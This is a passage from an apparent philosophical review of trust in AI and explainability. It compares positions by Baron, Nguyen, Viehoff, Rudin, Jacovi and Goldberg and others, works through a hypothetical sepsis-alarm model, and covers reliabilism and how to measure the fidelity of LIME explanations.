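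Baron argues that it can be reasonable to rely on a system that nobody can explain. A driver who knows nothing about engines can assume that an engineer does, but Baron imagines a case where nobody has that knowledge. Someone finds an alien device in a field that recommends recipes, and over time she discovers that she nearly always likes them. It seems reasonable for her to rely on the device even if no human could ever explain it. Baron grants that an explanation would make it easier to rely on the device, but this only shows that explanations are helpful, not that they are necessary.

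The next notion of trust is an unquestioning attitude, in which a person relies on something without continually asking whether she should. Baron thinks adopting this attitude is partly a decision, which people often make for practical reasons, because constant questioning would get in the way of using the thing at all. He also thinks evidence that a system has worked well over time is a good enough reason to adopt the attitude. Convenience alone would be a poor justification, since not questioning a bad model is equally convenient, so Baron's case rests on the evidence.

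A third notion is discretionary authority. Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, uses it to describe clinicians who give an AI authority over certain medical questions, and a panel of experts adopted a similar minimal definition in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*. Baron compares it to giving a lawyer power of attorney. The clinician expects that the AI will do its job, and also that it ought to. The second expectation doesn't require the AI to have obligations, since people expect the same of a car under warranty, and if it breaks down, it is the manufacturer, not the car, that may have wronged the owner. Nickel likewise tries to account for discretionary authority without committing to trust in the AI itself. Baron counts this among the moderate notions, which suit AI and on his view do not require explainability.

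Strong notions of trust require an extra factor, such as goodwill or commitment. Someone who trusts a friend in this way to look after her cat has expectations about his motives, so good behaviour may not be enough, and she needs some understanding of why he acts as he does. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a paper by Ryan, describes a sexist boss whose female employees could trust him if trust were only a prediction from past behaviour. Many people would hesitate to call this trust because his motives towards the women are wrong, even if he is predictable.

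Baron agrees that this kind of trust requires explainability, in the broad sense of understanding why someone acts. But he thinks it is a mistake to trust current AI systems in this way, because they do not have a mind capable of goodwill. People can still feel such trust in a machine, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would call it unwarranted because it is not plausible, meaning that the conditions it requires do not exist.

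Although their conclusions differ, von Eschenbach and Baron both think that moral trust depends on the other party's reasons, and both end up placing it in the people around the AI. They disagree about what an explanation could change. For von Eschenbach, opacity prevents people from making a judgement they could otherwise make. If Baron is right that the system has no mind, it has no goodwill for even a perfect explanation to reveal.

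Baron's division leaves out requirements people can have about how a system works that concern neither its accuracy nor its motives. Suppose a lender promises applicants that its model will not take their religion into account. This is a contract in the sense used by Jacovi and colleagues, and a system can keep or break it without having a mind. The lender can partly check this by changing the recorded religion and seeing whether the score moves, but it is harder to rule out that the model infers religion from a surname and a postcode. A faithful explanation might be the most direct evidence available. This does not make explanations necessary, but the premise that suitable trust does not need them has to hold for promises like this one as well as for accuracy, and the example of the alien recipe device does not show that it does.

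### Whether opacity rules out trust

Ning Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). According to Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Baron claims that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis, meaning roughly that its past performance supports a prediction about its future performance. Fan claims that opacity disqualifies such a system as an object of trust. Of Baron's three premises, this contradicts only the third, that the kinds of trust suited to AI do not require explainability. Someone could agree with Fan and still think that people should not expect goodwill from a machine. Robertson defends the third premise and argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan thinks.

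Fan's claim is hard to maintain as a general rule. An experienced nurse may be good at noticing which patients are about to get worse without being able to say what she notices. Her colleagues trust her judgement because she has often been right. If opacity alone ruled out trust, they would be wrong to trust her. One could reply that they also know she cares about the patients, but that is a reason for the strong kind of trust, and for Fan's claim to hold, opacity must rule out the moderate kinds too.

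A good record never guarantees the next result, but that is no reason to withhold trust from AI either. In a similar dispute about AI in science, Peters (2024) points out in *Living with Uncertainty* that induction always carries a risk of being wrong, even when people do all the research themselves. Anyone who required certainty would have to stop trusting human scientists too.

Fan's objection is stronger when framed as a question about when an inductive basis for trust is sound. Suppose the sepsis model that treats an order for a blood culture as a sign of infection was right for 950 of its last 1,000 patients. The hospital then begins ordering cultures for everyone who arrives with a fever. The model's record comes from conditions that no longer exist, and the nurse could not learn this from the record. If she knew that the model depended on the culture order, she would see the problem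 at once.

Testing the system again on patients admitted under the new policy would also reveal the problem, so even here the explanation is not strictly necessary. But somebody has to suspect a problem before they run the test. And in the first weeks of a new disease there may be no suitable cases to test, so an explanation could be the only evidence that the old record still applies.

This limits what Baron can claim but does not refute him, because his claim covers only systems with a sound inductive basis. When conditions have changed and nobody has retested the system, that basis is missing, so he need not say that trust is appropriate. What evidence of reliability would be enough is a separate question. Fan's objection counts more against giving a system discretionary authority than against simply relying on it. A client gives her lawyer discretion partly so that he can deal with situations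 neither of them foresaw, and a record of past cases is least reliable as a guide to those situations.

### Trusting a rope

Baron's third premise is easier to accept if people can trust things that have no minds. Most philosophers of trust have assumed that they cannot. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that trust that requires a mind is only one form of trust, and that people constantly place another form in objects. To trust something in this second sense is to rely on it without questioning its reliability.

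Nguyen thinks about other things when he walks on ordinary ground, but he examines the ground before each step when he crosses a muddy field full of gopher holes. He relies on the ground in both cases but trusts only the ordinary ground. He finds the same distinction in a trail-running manual's advice not to trust wooden bridges and stiles. Runners may have no other way across, so the advice is to slow down and pay attention while relying on the wood.

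This trust is a general disposition not to question, so it comes in degrees and survives an occasional doubt. It can also follow careful thought. A climber may inspect an old rope on the ground, decide it is sound, and then stop thinking about it once she is on the rock face. Nguyen thinks people need such attitudes because nobody has the time or attention to keep re-examining everything they depend on.

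The usual objection is that only people can betray us, so we can trust only people. Nguyen accepts that the possibility of betrayal is a sign of trust, but points out that people naturally speak of being betrayed by the ground after an earthquake, or by their own shaking hands. He explains this by treating trust as a way of making something part of one's own agency. When a person stops double-checking her online calendar and just follows it, it serves as part of her memory. If it fails, she feels much as she would if her memory failed. Nguyen does not claim that the calendar deserves moral criticism.

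Someone who feels betrayed by a calendar may really feel betrayed by the company that made it, as the philosopher Sanford Goldberg suggests about designed objects. Nguyen gives two reasons to think this explanation is incomplete. First, some objects, including machine learning algorithms, have developed beyond their makers' understanding. Second, trusting an object can be different from trusting its maker. A climber with an old rope wants to know whether it is still safe after years of falls and sunlight, and can't tell that from the manufacturer's good intentions. Similarly, a hospital could ask whether a five-year-old model is still safe to use, even if honest and careful people built it.

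If this is trust, it does not require explanations. A walker can trust the ground without knowing any geology. As in Ferrario and Loi's account, a nurse who studies the explanation of every alarm is not trusting the model.

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) treats trust as what people need when explanations fail. It models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge. In this model, an explanation can fail even when the explainer knows everything relevant, communicates perfectly and shares the listener's goals, and greater knowledge can make explaining harder. The paper concludes that trust in AI may be permanently necessary. This result is theoretical, so it does not show how often explanations fail in practice. It also does not show that trust in AI is warranted, even if it is necessary.

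### Whether to use the word for machines

According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called the term "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense and suspected that it served as "ethics washing", a way of appearing ethical without changing anything. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI*, treats whether people should talk about trusting AI as a problem in conceptual engineering, which means asking what a concept should be like given what people need it for.

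Viehoff proposes four tests for a concept of trust. It should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain things, fit people's emotional responses, and make sense of distrust. Accounts on which only agents can be trusted have an obvious advantage in explaining betrayal between people. Nguyen's account also does fairly well on the first three tests. It distinguishes the two ways of walking on the ground, explains why the walker looks down in only one of them, and offers some explanation of why a broken rope feels like more than a disappointment.

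The fourth test produces Viehoff's most original point. Philosophers who limit trust to agents usually want to keep people from trusting machines too easily, but their accounts also limit people's ability to distrust machines. Suppose a patient says she distrusts the model that decides who gets a scan first. If trust and distrust apply only to agents, she has misused the word. She could say she distrusts the hospital instead, but she may think well of the staff and still suspect that the model underrates patients like her.

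Viehoff concludes that some prominent arguments against extending the word "trust" to AI are not decisive. This seems right, but extending the word could also mislead people. Even if a philosopher stipulates that trusting a model means only taking an unquestioning attitude toward it, a patient who reads that a model is "trustworthy" may think it has her interests at heart. Viehoff considers situations like this, in which people use a concept in a way that differs from its official meaning. The misunderstanding seems especially likely when the model's outputs come with what look like reasons.

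### Whether XAI can supply reasons

A friend who looks after someone's cat can say why he does it, and his answer may give the owner grounds for the strong kind of trust. An XAI method that could give a model's reasons would answer von Eschenbach's demand to know why the model decided as it did. Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that no XAI method can give a model's reasons. Graff disagrees with Zerilli and with Baum and colleagues, who hold that explanations of AI outputs can be reason explanations.

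A reason explanation cites the considerations for which someone acted. If a nurse called a doctor because her patient's lactate was high, she took the high lactate to count in favour of calling. Philosophers have two main kinds of theory about what makes such an explanation true, and Graff argues that neither fits XAI.

On causal or dispositional theories, an explanation of a person's action is true because of the states in that person that led to it, such as a nurse's belief that high lactate is dangerous and her wish to prevent harm. A feature attribution may correctly show that lactate raised a model's score, but Graff finds it unclear how an opaque model's states could amount to treating lactate as a reason. Lactate can raise the score as heat raises the mercury in a thermometer, without anything treating it as a reason for an alarm.

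According to interpretative theories, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. The decision-maker must therefore have concerns and beliefs that people can recognise, and whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions accurately, such as why this patient's lactate mattered more than her normal blood pressure. A list of weights shows that lactate counted for more, but not why it should.

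Language models are a harder case because they can answer such questions for as long as anyone keeps asking. The answers must also be accurate, and the ability to keep producing them does not guarantee that.

Graff concludes that it is better to think of XAI outputs as other kinds of explanation, such as causal ones, and warns that calling them reasons could create false expectations and perhaps over-reliance. If this is right, it is another argument for Baron's second premise, because trust that needs the other party's reasons does not suit a system that has none. But causal explanations can still help with the other half of von Eschenbach's demand, to know how a system works. The dermatologist in Ferrario and Loi's example had good reason to reject a prediction based on pixels far from the lesion, and could do so without imagining that the AI had motives.

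People often misreport why they acted, and nobody can trace a decision through a doctor's brain. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* nevertheless argues that it isn't a double standard to accept a doctor's stated reasons and reject a model's, because giving a reason can regulate what a person does afterwards. If a doctor tells a patient that she never operates without a second scan, he can hold her to it, and she has some motive to live up to it even if the statement was a little flattering when she made it. A post hoc explanation describes one output and doesn't change how the model processes the next patient's case.

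One can also give good reasons for a decision without claiming that they produced the model's output. *Justifiability and AI* relies on the distinction between motivating reasons, which are why someone acted, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. A dangerously high lactate level is a normative reason to treat a patient, whatever set off the alarm. The paper defends justifiability as a goal in its own right, partly because critics have described post hoc explanations as mere rationalisations.

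Somebody still has to justify the decision and answer for it. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that people need to be able to explain the final decision, not the AI system. He recommends avoiding uses in which the AI largely replaces the decision-maker and a person only checks its outputs. He favours designs in which people can explain their decisions without referring to the AI. On the sepsis ward, the alarm might bring a doctor to the bedside sooner, but she would examine the patient herself. She could then tell the family that she started antibiotics because of the fever and the falling blood pressure, and they could decide whether to trust her.

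## The view that tested reliability can replace explanations

People have good reason to rely on Baron's alien recipe device because its recipes keep turning out well. Few real systems are as easy to judge. A hospital that wants to use an opaque model because it works must first decide what counts as evidence that it works. Computational reliabilism is a detailed account of how the hospital could decide this without an explanation of the model.

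### Beliefs from a reliable process

Reliabilism, in its simplest form, is the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, whether or not the believer knows why it is reliable. For example, a woman who recognises her sister across a station is justified in believing it is her sister, although she could not describe how she recognises faces.

Durán and Formanek developed computational reliabilism for computer simulations in 2018, and Durán and Jongsma applied it to medical AI in 2021. In one of their examples, doctors are justified in trusting an AI's recommended chemotherapy dose because the AI is reliable, and nobody has to explain the dose. Durán and Pozzi define a reliable algorithm as one that consistently gives scientifically valuable outputs more often than not.

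Under this definition, a model's reliability depends on which outputs one counts. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and that the sepsis model raises an alarm for 16 of them and for 98 of the other 980. It classifies 898 patients correctly, or almost 90%. But only 16 of its 114 alarms are true, so a nurse who concluded from an alarm that a patient had sepsis would be wrong about six times out of seven. The alarm does justify the weaker belief that the patient is about seven times as likely as average to have sepsis, which is a good reason to examine the patient.

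Some philosophers think trustworthiness requires more than reliability. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, hold that a trustworthy AI must meet obligations that come from its function. A cancer detector whose design left out common tumours might work exactly as designed and still fail to meet its obligations.

### Three kinds of evidence about the sepsis model

According to computational reliabilism, evidence that a system is reliable comes from how people build, test and use it. Durán and Pozzi describe three kinds of such evidence, which they call reliability indicators.

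The first indicator is technical performance, including the quality of the data. For the sepsis model, engineers would check that the software does what they intended, for example that it never reads a Fahrenheit temperature as Celsius. They would then test its predictions on patients whose records they hadn't used to build it, preferably at another hospital. This indicator also covers whether the test suits the purpose. If the engineers counted every alarm before a diagnosis as a success, the model could score well by raising alarms only minutes before doctors diagnosed sepsis themselves.

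The second indicator is scientific practice, which includes how medical knowledge enters the model and its data. Specialists would ask which definition of sepsis the engineers used to label past cases and whether each input makes medical sense. They might well object to using an order for a blood culture as an input, because it records a doctor's suspicion rather than the state of the patient's body. Durán and Pozzi mention a network that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with 95% accuracy. Buijsman pointed out in 2026 that such a system would fail the test of computational reliabilism however accurate it was, because experts do not regard facial structure as a reliable sign of criminality.

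The specialists can object to the use of the culture order without looking inside the model, because the order is on the list of inputs. They could not do the same if the model learned to detect a doctor's suspicion from the wording of the notes.

The third indicator is scrutiny by the wider community. Durán and Pozzi illustrate it with BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team behind the system agreed to be cautious about recommending it for those patients. For the sepsis model, other hospitals would try it and publish their results, including bad ones, and regulators would review those results.

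A hospital will rarely have all of this evidence, and may have only the seller's accuracy figure. Durán and Pozzi call the resulting problem the "tyranny of the few", because the few available indicators can have too much influence and nobody knows how many are enough. They also worry about rare but serious failures. If a generally reliable system wrongly classifies one patient with cancer as healthy, it still counts as reliable, and it is unclear whether her doctors may go on using it as before.

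### Whether explanations need explanations

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot justify belief in a model's outputs. Suppose an explanation method identifies lactate as the cause of the alarm. The nurse needs a reason to believe this, since the method may be biased or may have overlooked an important variable. If a second method confirms the first, she needs a reason to believe the second, and so on. Durán and Pozzi think the regress can be ended either by continuing until some method is simple enough for people to check directly, which they consider impractical, or by accepting a method on faith.

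*Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman 2023), a critical review of four arguments against requiring explanations, replies that most explanation methods are not themselves opaque. People need to know whether a method's reports are accurate, and they can sometimes check this without a further method. For example, if the alarm would have stayed silent at a heart rate of 96 according to a counterfactual explanation, an engineer can enter 96 and see whether it does.

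Reliabilists also seem committed to another way of ending the regress. If a good record justifies belief in a model's outputs, it should equally justify belief in an explanation method's outputs. Engineers could test the method on models whose workings they know, then rely on it as the hospital relies on the sepsis model.

### Treatments that nobody could explain

In 2019 the bioethicist Alex John London argued that medicine already relies on evidence of this kind. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and how it works remains uncertain. London adds that doctors have chosen treatments based on convincing theories that later proved false, and some of those treatments hurt patients. He concludes that where medicine does not understand the underlying causes, it is wrong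 to prefer an explainable model to a more accurate one, because the less accurate model may leave patients undiagnosed.

Buijsman objects that a treatment differs from the decision to prescribe it. A doctor who cannot say how lithium works can still say why she prescribed it, for example because it helped patients with similar symptoms in trials. Because a diagnostic model makes part of the decision, he compares it to an MRI scanner rather than a drug, and people can explain in detail how an MRI scanner works.

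This objection is only partly convincing. A doctor who responds to the sepsis alarm can also give a reason, namely that the model did well on similar patients. But she cannot say what about this patient set off the alarm, whereas she can say which of a patient's symptoms led her to prescribe lithium.

London's analogy also implies a higher standard of testing than accuracy on old records. A drug trial measures what happens to the people who take the drug. An equivalent trial of the sepsis model would switch on the alarm in randomly chosen wards and compare deaths there with deaths in the other wards. This would test the nurses and the model together, much as Ferrario and Loi recommend for doctors and AI.

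The two kinds of test can give different results. Buijsman cites a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI. Recruiters with an 85% accurate AI did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

### Whether people meet the standard

London also asks why AI should be held to a higher standard of transparency than people. Peters makes a similar argument against the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who holds that scientists cannot take responsibility for an opaque system's classifications because they cannot explain the criteria behind each one. Peters replies that human classifiers cannot do this either, since irrelevant features may influence them without their noticing. If Koskinen's standard ruled out trust in opaque AI, it would also rule out trust in scientists.

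He describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to plaques in a particular region, mention her training on thousands of scans, and cite her record of accurate diagnoses. These are strong reasons to accept her conclusion, although nobody can confirm that the plaques led her to it. An opaque model could come with a highlighted scan, details of its training, and a measured accuracy.

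This is a good argument against demanding complete transparency, but not for doing without explanations. The neuroradiologist offers an explanation as well as a track record, so equal treatment would mean requiring both from the model. Peters says reliability is not enough. He also expects developers to have experts validate the model, to monitor it in use and to provide sufficiently faithful post hoc explanations.

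### Justifying the decision instead

A model can be reliable and still make decisions that are hard to defend. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people can trust a model they do not understand if it is reliable and justifiable. They call a model justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. The justification consists of normative reasons, regardless of what actually produced the decision.

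They compare this to an appeal in an American court. The appeal judge may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is too favourable to the police. But her job is to look for legal errors and decide whether the reasons in his written opinion are sound, not to find out what really motivated him.

The main example is Tom, a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. A feature attribution would give him an approximate account of the calculation but no moral reason to accept the result. To justify his position, the hospital would have to compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his likely years of healthy life with those of other patients. It might also insist that race and religion play no part.

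In an extreme version, the first 50 places all go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the next 50 all go to healthy Black patients in their twenties, including Tom, in 57th place. Babic and his co-authors find it hard to see how this could be justified. They consider the reply that a coin toss decided the order. A coin toss might be an acceptable way to ration vaccines in an emergency, but it seems wrong for kidneys. They leave open how much weight to give the process and the outcome, and they think people, not software, should justify the decision.

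They also argue that understanding is not sufficient for trust. For example, a simple, transparent and otherwise fair algorithm might lower a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less.

But the same example shows why transparency is useful. People lose trust in the algorithm because they can see the rule about cars, and someone who saw only the queue would probably never think to look for it. Errors about individuals cause a similar problem. If the algorithm placed Tom low because his record gave the wrong blood group, the hospital's general reasons might be excellent but not apply to him. The comparison with appeals is also imperfect, because the trial judge wrote the opinion under review, while an opaque model gives no reasons and the hospital has to supply them.

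Normative reasons could help the hospital decide how high to set the sepsis model's alarm threshold. A lower threshold would catch more cases but take nurses away from other patients more often. The hospital cannot use these reasons to determine whether a particular patient has sepsis, so the model must also be reliable.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, define justifiability differently, as an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct. They argue that justifiability in this sense serves fairness, trustworthiness and contestability better than transparency does. This definition is stricter, because the sepsis model would presumably have to provide evidence that the patient was ill, not just a reliable alarm.

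### Certified models

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), a larger group of more than forty researchers from universities and technology companies, would replace explanations for users with testing by experts. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, they object to post hoc explanations meant to win or calibrate users' trust, but not to interpretable models or to developers using explanation methods to find faults.

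Proponents of this view argue that a readable explanation of an opaque model inevitably loses some fidelity, because a model with a simple and completely faithful explanation would not be opaque.

This means an explanation can't be both simple and complete, but a simple one can leave out a great deal and still be true. The explanation given to the nurse, for example, included only the blood culture order.

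In the first part of Afroogh and colleagues' programme, interactive AI, experts would agree on how to test systems and then certify their performance. The second, AI epistemology, would give the field firmer scientific foundations. The third would adapt systems to particular communities of users. The fourth would continue research into how models work internally, without presenting the findings as explanations of the world. The programme thus separates the practical question of whether people can rely on an output from the scientific question of how the model produced it.

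Under such a scheme, intensive-care specialists might test the sepsis model and certify it for adults on surgical wards. The nurse would rely on their certificate much as patients rely on doctors without understanding pharmacology. This seems sensible, since specialists have time to study a model and a nurse on a night shift does not. But it also means she has to trust the certifiers. *Justifiability and AI* makes the same point about medicines, which people would not trust if they believed the regulator had no interest in patient safety.

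### When the patients change

The main objection to relying on tests is that a good record can go out of date, as it did when the hospital began ordering more blood cultures. Even new results can hide the problem. Suppose the model catches 80% of sepsis cases on the surgical wards, partly because it treats a raised white cell count as a warning sign. The hospital then opens a cancer ward. Chemotherapy often lowers the white cell count, so a patient there may have a serious infection without a raised count, and the model catches only 30% of these cases. If the new ward has a tenth of the hospital's sepsis cases, the overall rate becomes

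0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%

A hospital with 50 cases every three months would now catch 37 or 38 of them instead of 40. Chance often produces a difference that small, so anyone looking at the total would have little reason to worry.

Defenders answer that hospitals should keep testing. Durán's definition of a reliable algorithm covers how people use and maintain it as well as how they built it, so a good result from years ago is not enough. If the hospital checked each ward separately, it would find that the model caught one or two of the five cases on the cancer ward when it should have caught four. It could also require retesting before using the model on any new kind of patient.

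Retesting depends on someone suspecting that a change matters, and few people would suspect a new laboratory machine. A cancer specialist who saw an accurate explanation that listed the white cell count could have recognized the risk before the new ward admitted its first patient. A validation report that described the original patients might also have helped her recognize it, but only if she wondered how her own patients differed.

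Monitoring is also difficult when people act on a model's outputs. Buijsman notes that this can make accuracy hard to define. If a nurse responds to an alarm and early antibiotics stop the infection, the patient never develops sepsis, and the hospital may record a false alarm. The model could then appear to get worse because its alarms led to effective treatment.

The hospital also cannot assume the nurses will notice when the model gets worse. Buijsman describes a 2024 study by Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with help from a chatbot. Those who received only answers relied on it just as much after its accuracy dropped.

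### What is left of the case for explanations

Buijsman's review also includes an argument by Scott Robbins, who thinks that requiring explanations would make machine learning pointless. Robbins argues that an explanation of a decision is useful only to someone who knows which considerations are acceptable, and that people who already know this could write the considerations into an ordinary program.

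Buijsman replies that people can often judge a decision without being able to write rules for making it. They can recognise good driving, for example, but struggle to describe in full how to drive. *Justifiability and AI* instead replies that a law school might agree to consider only applicants' college grades and admission test scores, and still need machine learning to work out how much weight to give each.

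Maya Krishnan considers each purpose of explanation in turn and argues that other methods can serve it. For example, people can look for discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups and examining the training data. Buijsman largely accepts this but thinks explanations might still help find problems that such checks miss.

Buijsman is less convinced that tested reliability can replace explanations in individual cases. Software can flag a patient who is unlike those in the training data, but the flag doesn't show the nurse whether the model handled that patient sensibly. The same difficulty arises when a doctor's judgment differs from a model's output. Krishnan thinks it is enough to know which features the doctor and the model each used. Buijsman replies that both may have used the same features but weighted them differently, in which case the doctor needs to know which weighting was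 better. He admits that it is partly an empirical question whether people spot more mistakes when they understand why a model gave its output.

Buijsman thinks the need for explanations depends on what is at stake and on how well people can find and correct mistakes without them, and he does not claim to have proved that they are necessary. In 2026 he conceded that if an opaque system leads to better results even though its mistakes are harder to find and correct, outcomes give no reason to replace it with a less accurate process that people can explain. His review also allows for the possibility that current methods fail to make opaque models understandable and that people are unwilling to use models they don't understand. In that case, he says, developers should work on interpretable models instead.

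## The view that explanations should be faithful to the model

On the faithfulness view, an explanation has to be true before anything else about it matters. A hospital that relies on test results could give its nurses no explanations, but any explanation it does give is a claim about how the model works, and that claim may be false. When a nurse reads that heart rate and lactate set off an alarm, the explanation is true only if they did, whether it raises or lowers her trust in the model.

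People who hold this view need ways to measure fidelity that don't depend on how anyone reacts to an explanation.

### How LIME measures its own error

LIME's formula includes such a measure. LIME chooses its simple model g, or surrogate, by adding a penalty for complexity, Ω, to the mismatch L between the surrogate and the opaque model f near the patient x, and keeping the total as low as possible. Ribeiro and colleagues calculate the mismatch as

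L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is one altered copy of the patient's record, and z′ is the same copy in terms a person can read, such as whether a particular symptom is present. For each copy, LIME takes the difference between the two models' scores, squares it and multiplies it by a weight, and then it adds up the results. The weight is

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the copy and the real record, and σ is a width that the developers choose. A copy at half this width gets a weight of 0.78, and a copy at twice the width gets 0.02. If the surrogate's score is off by 0.1 on the near copy, that adds about 0.008 to the mismatch. An error of 0.5 on the far copy adds only 0.005. The surrogate can therefore be badly wrong about very different patients and still count as a good description of the model near this one.

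The penalty Ω could be the depth of a decision tree or the number of weights in a sum. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues made the penalty infinite for any surrogate that used more than K inputs. The nurse may see six reasons for an alarm because the developers set K to six, even if the model used sixty inputs.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that developers could estimate an explanation's fidelity and show it to the user. How much this would help depends on how the developers measure fidelity. Suppose the developers of the sepsis model restrict the surrogate to vital signs and blood tests, and check it on 100 records of similar patients. The model raises an alarm for the 90 patients with a blood culture on order and for none of the other ten. The surrogate, which relies on lactate and heart rate, predicts an alarm for all 90 and for eight of the other ten. It therefore agrees with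 the model on 92 of the 100 records.

A nurse who read "92% fidelity" would probably be impressed. But a surrogate that predicted an alarm for everybody would have scored 90%, and all eight errors come from ignoring the culture order, which is what she most needs to know about. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a more demanding measure, R², which compares the surrogate's errors with those of a constant prediction. It equals 1 for a perfect surrogate and is negative for one that does worse than the constant. If an alarm counts as 1 and no alarm as 0, the surrogate here has squared errors of 8, against 9 for the best constant prediction, so

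R² = 1 − 8/9 = 0.11

LIME also draws its altered copies at random, so two runs for the same patient can produce different lists. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made their method fairly robust to this noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) later warned people not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations.

### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

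Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that post hoc "explanations must be wrong" because they can never be fully faithful to the model. An explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and people could use it and discard the original. She argues that courts and hospitals should use interpretable models instead.

The earlier reply, that an explanation can leave out a great deal and still be true, applies to a statement such as "the culture order set off the alarm". It is less convincing for a surrogate, because a surrogate makes its own predictions and some of them are false.

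Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Since nobody can be certain which cases those are, she concludes that people cannot trust the explanation or the model. This conclusion seems hasty. Doctors reasonably use medical tests that are sometimes wrong, and if they had to be certain, they could not rely on a model's test results either. But Rudin is right to worry about where the errors fall. In the example above, they all fell on patients without a blood culture on order, and those are the cases that reveal what the model depends on.

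Her better argument is that a surrogate can match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model works. Models that predict reoffending usually depend on age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could predict the scores fairly accurately with a rule about race, even if the model never used race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake in its analysis of COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. According to Rudin, it is entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race, except through its correlations with age and criminal history. If so, the disparity in the scores is still real, but it would be false to tell a defendant that COMPAS had counted his race against him. She proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

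Rudin proposes instead building models that people can follow directly. A three-rule model that used only age and number of past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. She points out that if clerks mistype 1% of these, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate, and London's argument about undiagnosed patients depends on this. Rudin calls it a myth that there has to be a trade-off, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and test results. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped her team correct the data, which significantly improved the predictions.

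A difference of 1% can matter. If a simpler sepsis model missed one more case in every hundred, ten more of every thousand patients with sepsis would go without a warning. But Rudin's argument shifts the burden of proof to the developers of opaque models. The sepsis model's temperatures and blood tests are structured data, so the hospital could fit an interpretable model to them and measure how much accuracy, if any, it would lose. Developers who have never tried this are not in a position to say that accuracy requires an opaque model.

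The argument is harder to apply to language models, since nobody knows how to write a short list of rules that answers questions in ordinary English. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe attempts to build more interpretable language models. For example, researchers have trained models with most of their weights forced to zero, which makes it easier to find the parts responsible for a given behaviour. But such a model would have to be much larger to match the abilities of an ordinary one. This is currently impractical, so a hospital that wants a language model has to accept an opaque one.

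### Why convincing people is not a test

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that asking doctors whether an explanation looks right tests only its plausibility. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need one. Comparing the explanation with the reasons an expert would give does not test faithfulness either, because when a model makes a mistake for a bad reason, a faithful explanation should look wrong.

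Jacovi and Goldberg also reject a more practical test, whether people make better decisions with the explanations than without them. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would accept more of the correct answers and do better at their task. The system would therefore pass a test that measured only people's decisions, even though every explanation it gave was false.

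Jacovi and Goldberg instead survey tests that compare explanations with the behaviour of models. One test, called erasure, is to delete the inputs that the explanation cites. If lactate and heart rate set off the alarm, deleting them from the record should usually stop it. If the alarm still sounds because of the culture order, the explanation fails. Another test is to change the record slightly, without affecting the alarm, and see whether the explanation changes.

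Each test depends on an assumption that can fail. Erasure assumes that inputs contribute independently. If a model raises the alarm when either lactate or the white cell count is high, and both are high, deleting one has no effect even though the model uses both. How often a surrogate agrees with the model measures fidelity only if models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. Rudin's example of age, criminal history and race shows that they may not.

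Because of such problems, counterexamples to any explanation method are easy to find, and Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to keep looking for them. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. The results can vary a lot. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME both failed its faithfulness test 6% of the time on house-price data, but on wine-quality data SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%. A hospital should therefore want figures for its own model rather than for the method in general.

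Jacovi and Goldberg warn that even the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" is unproven until someone tests it. Researchers used to describe attention, a mechanism in language models that assigns weights to words, as inherently interpretable, until experiments cast doubt on whether the weights showed how the models reached their answers.

### What language models write about their reasoning

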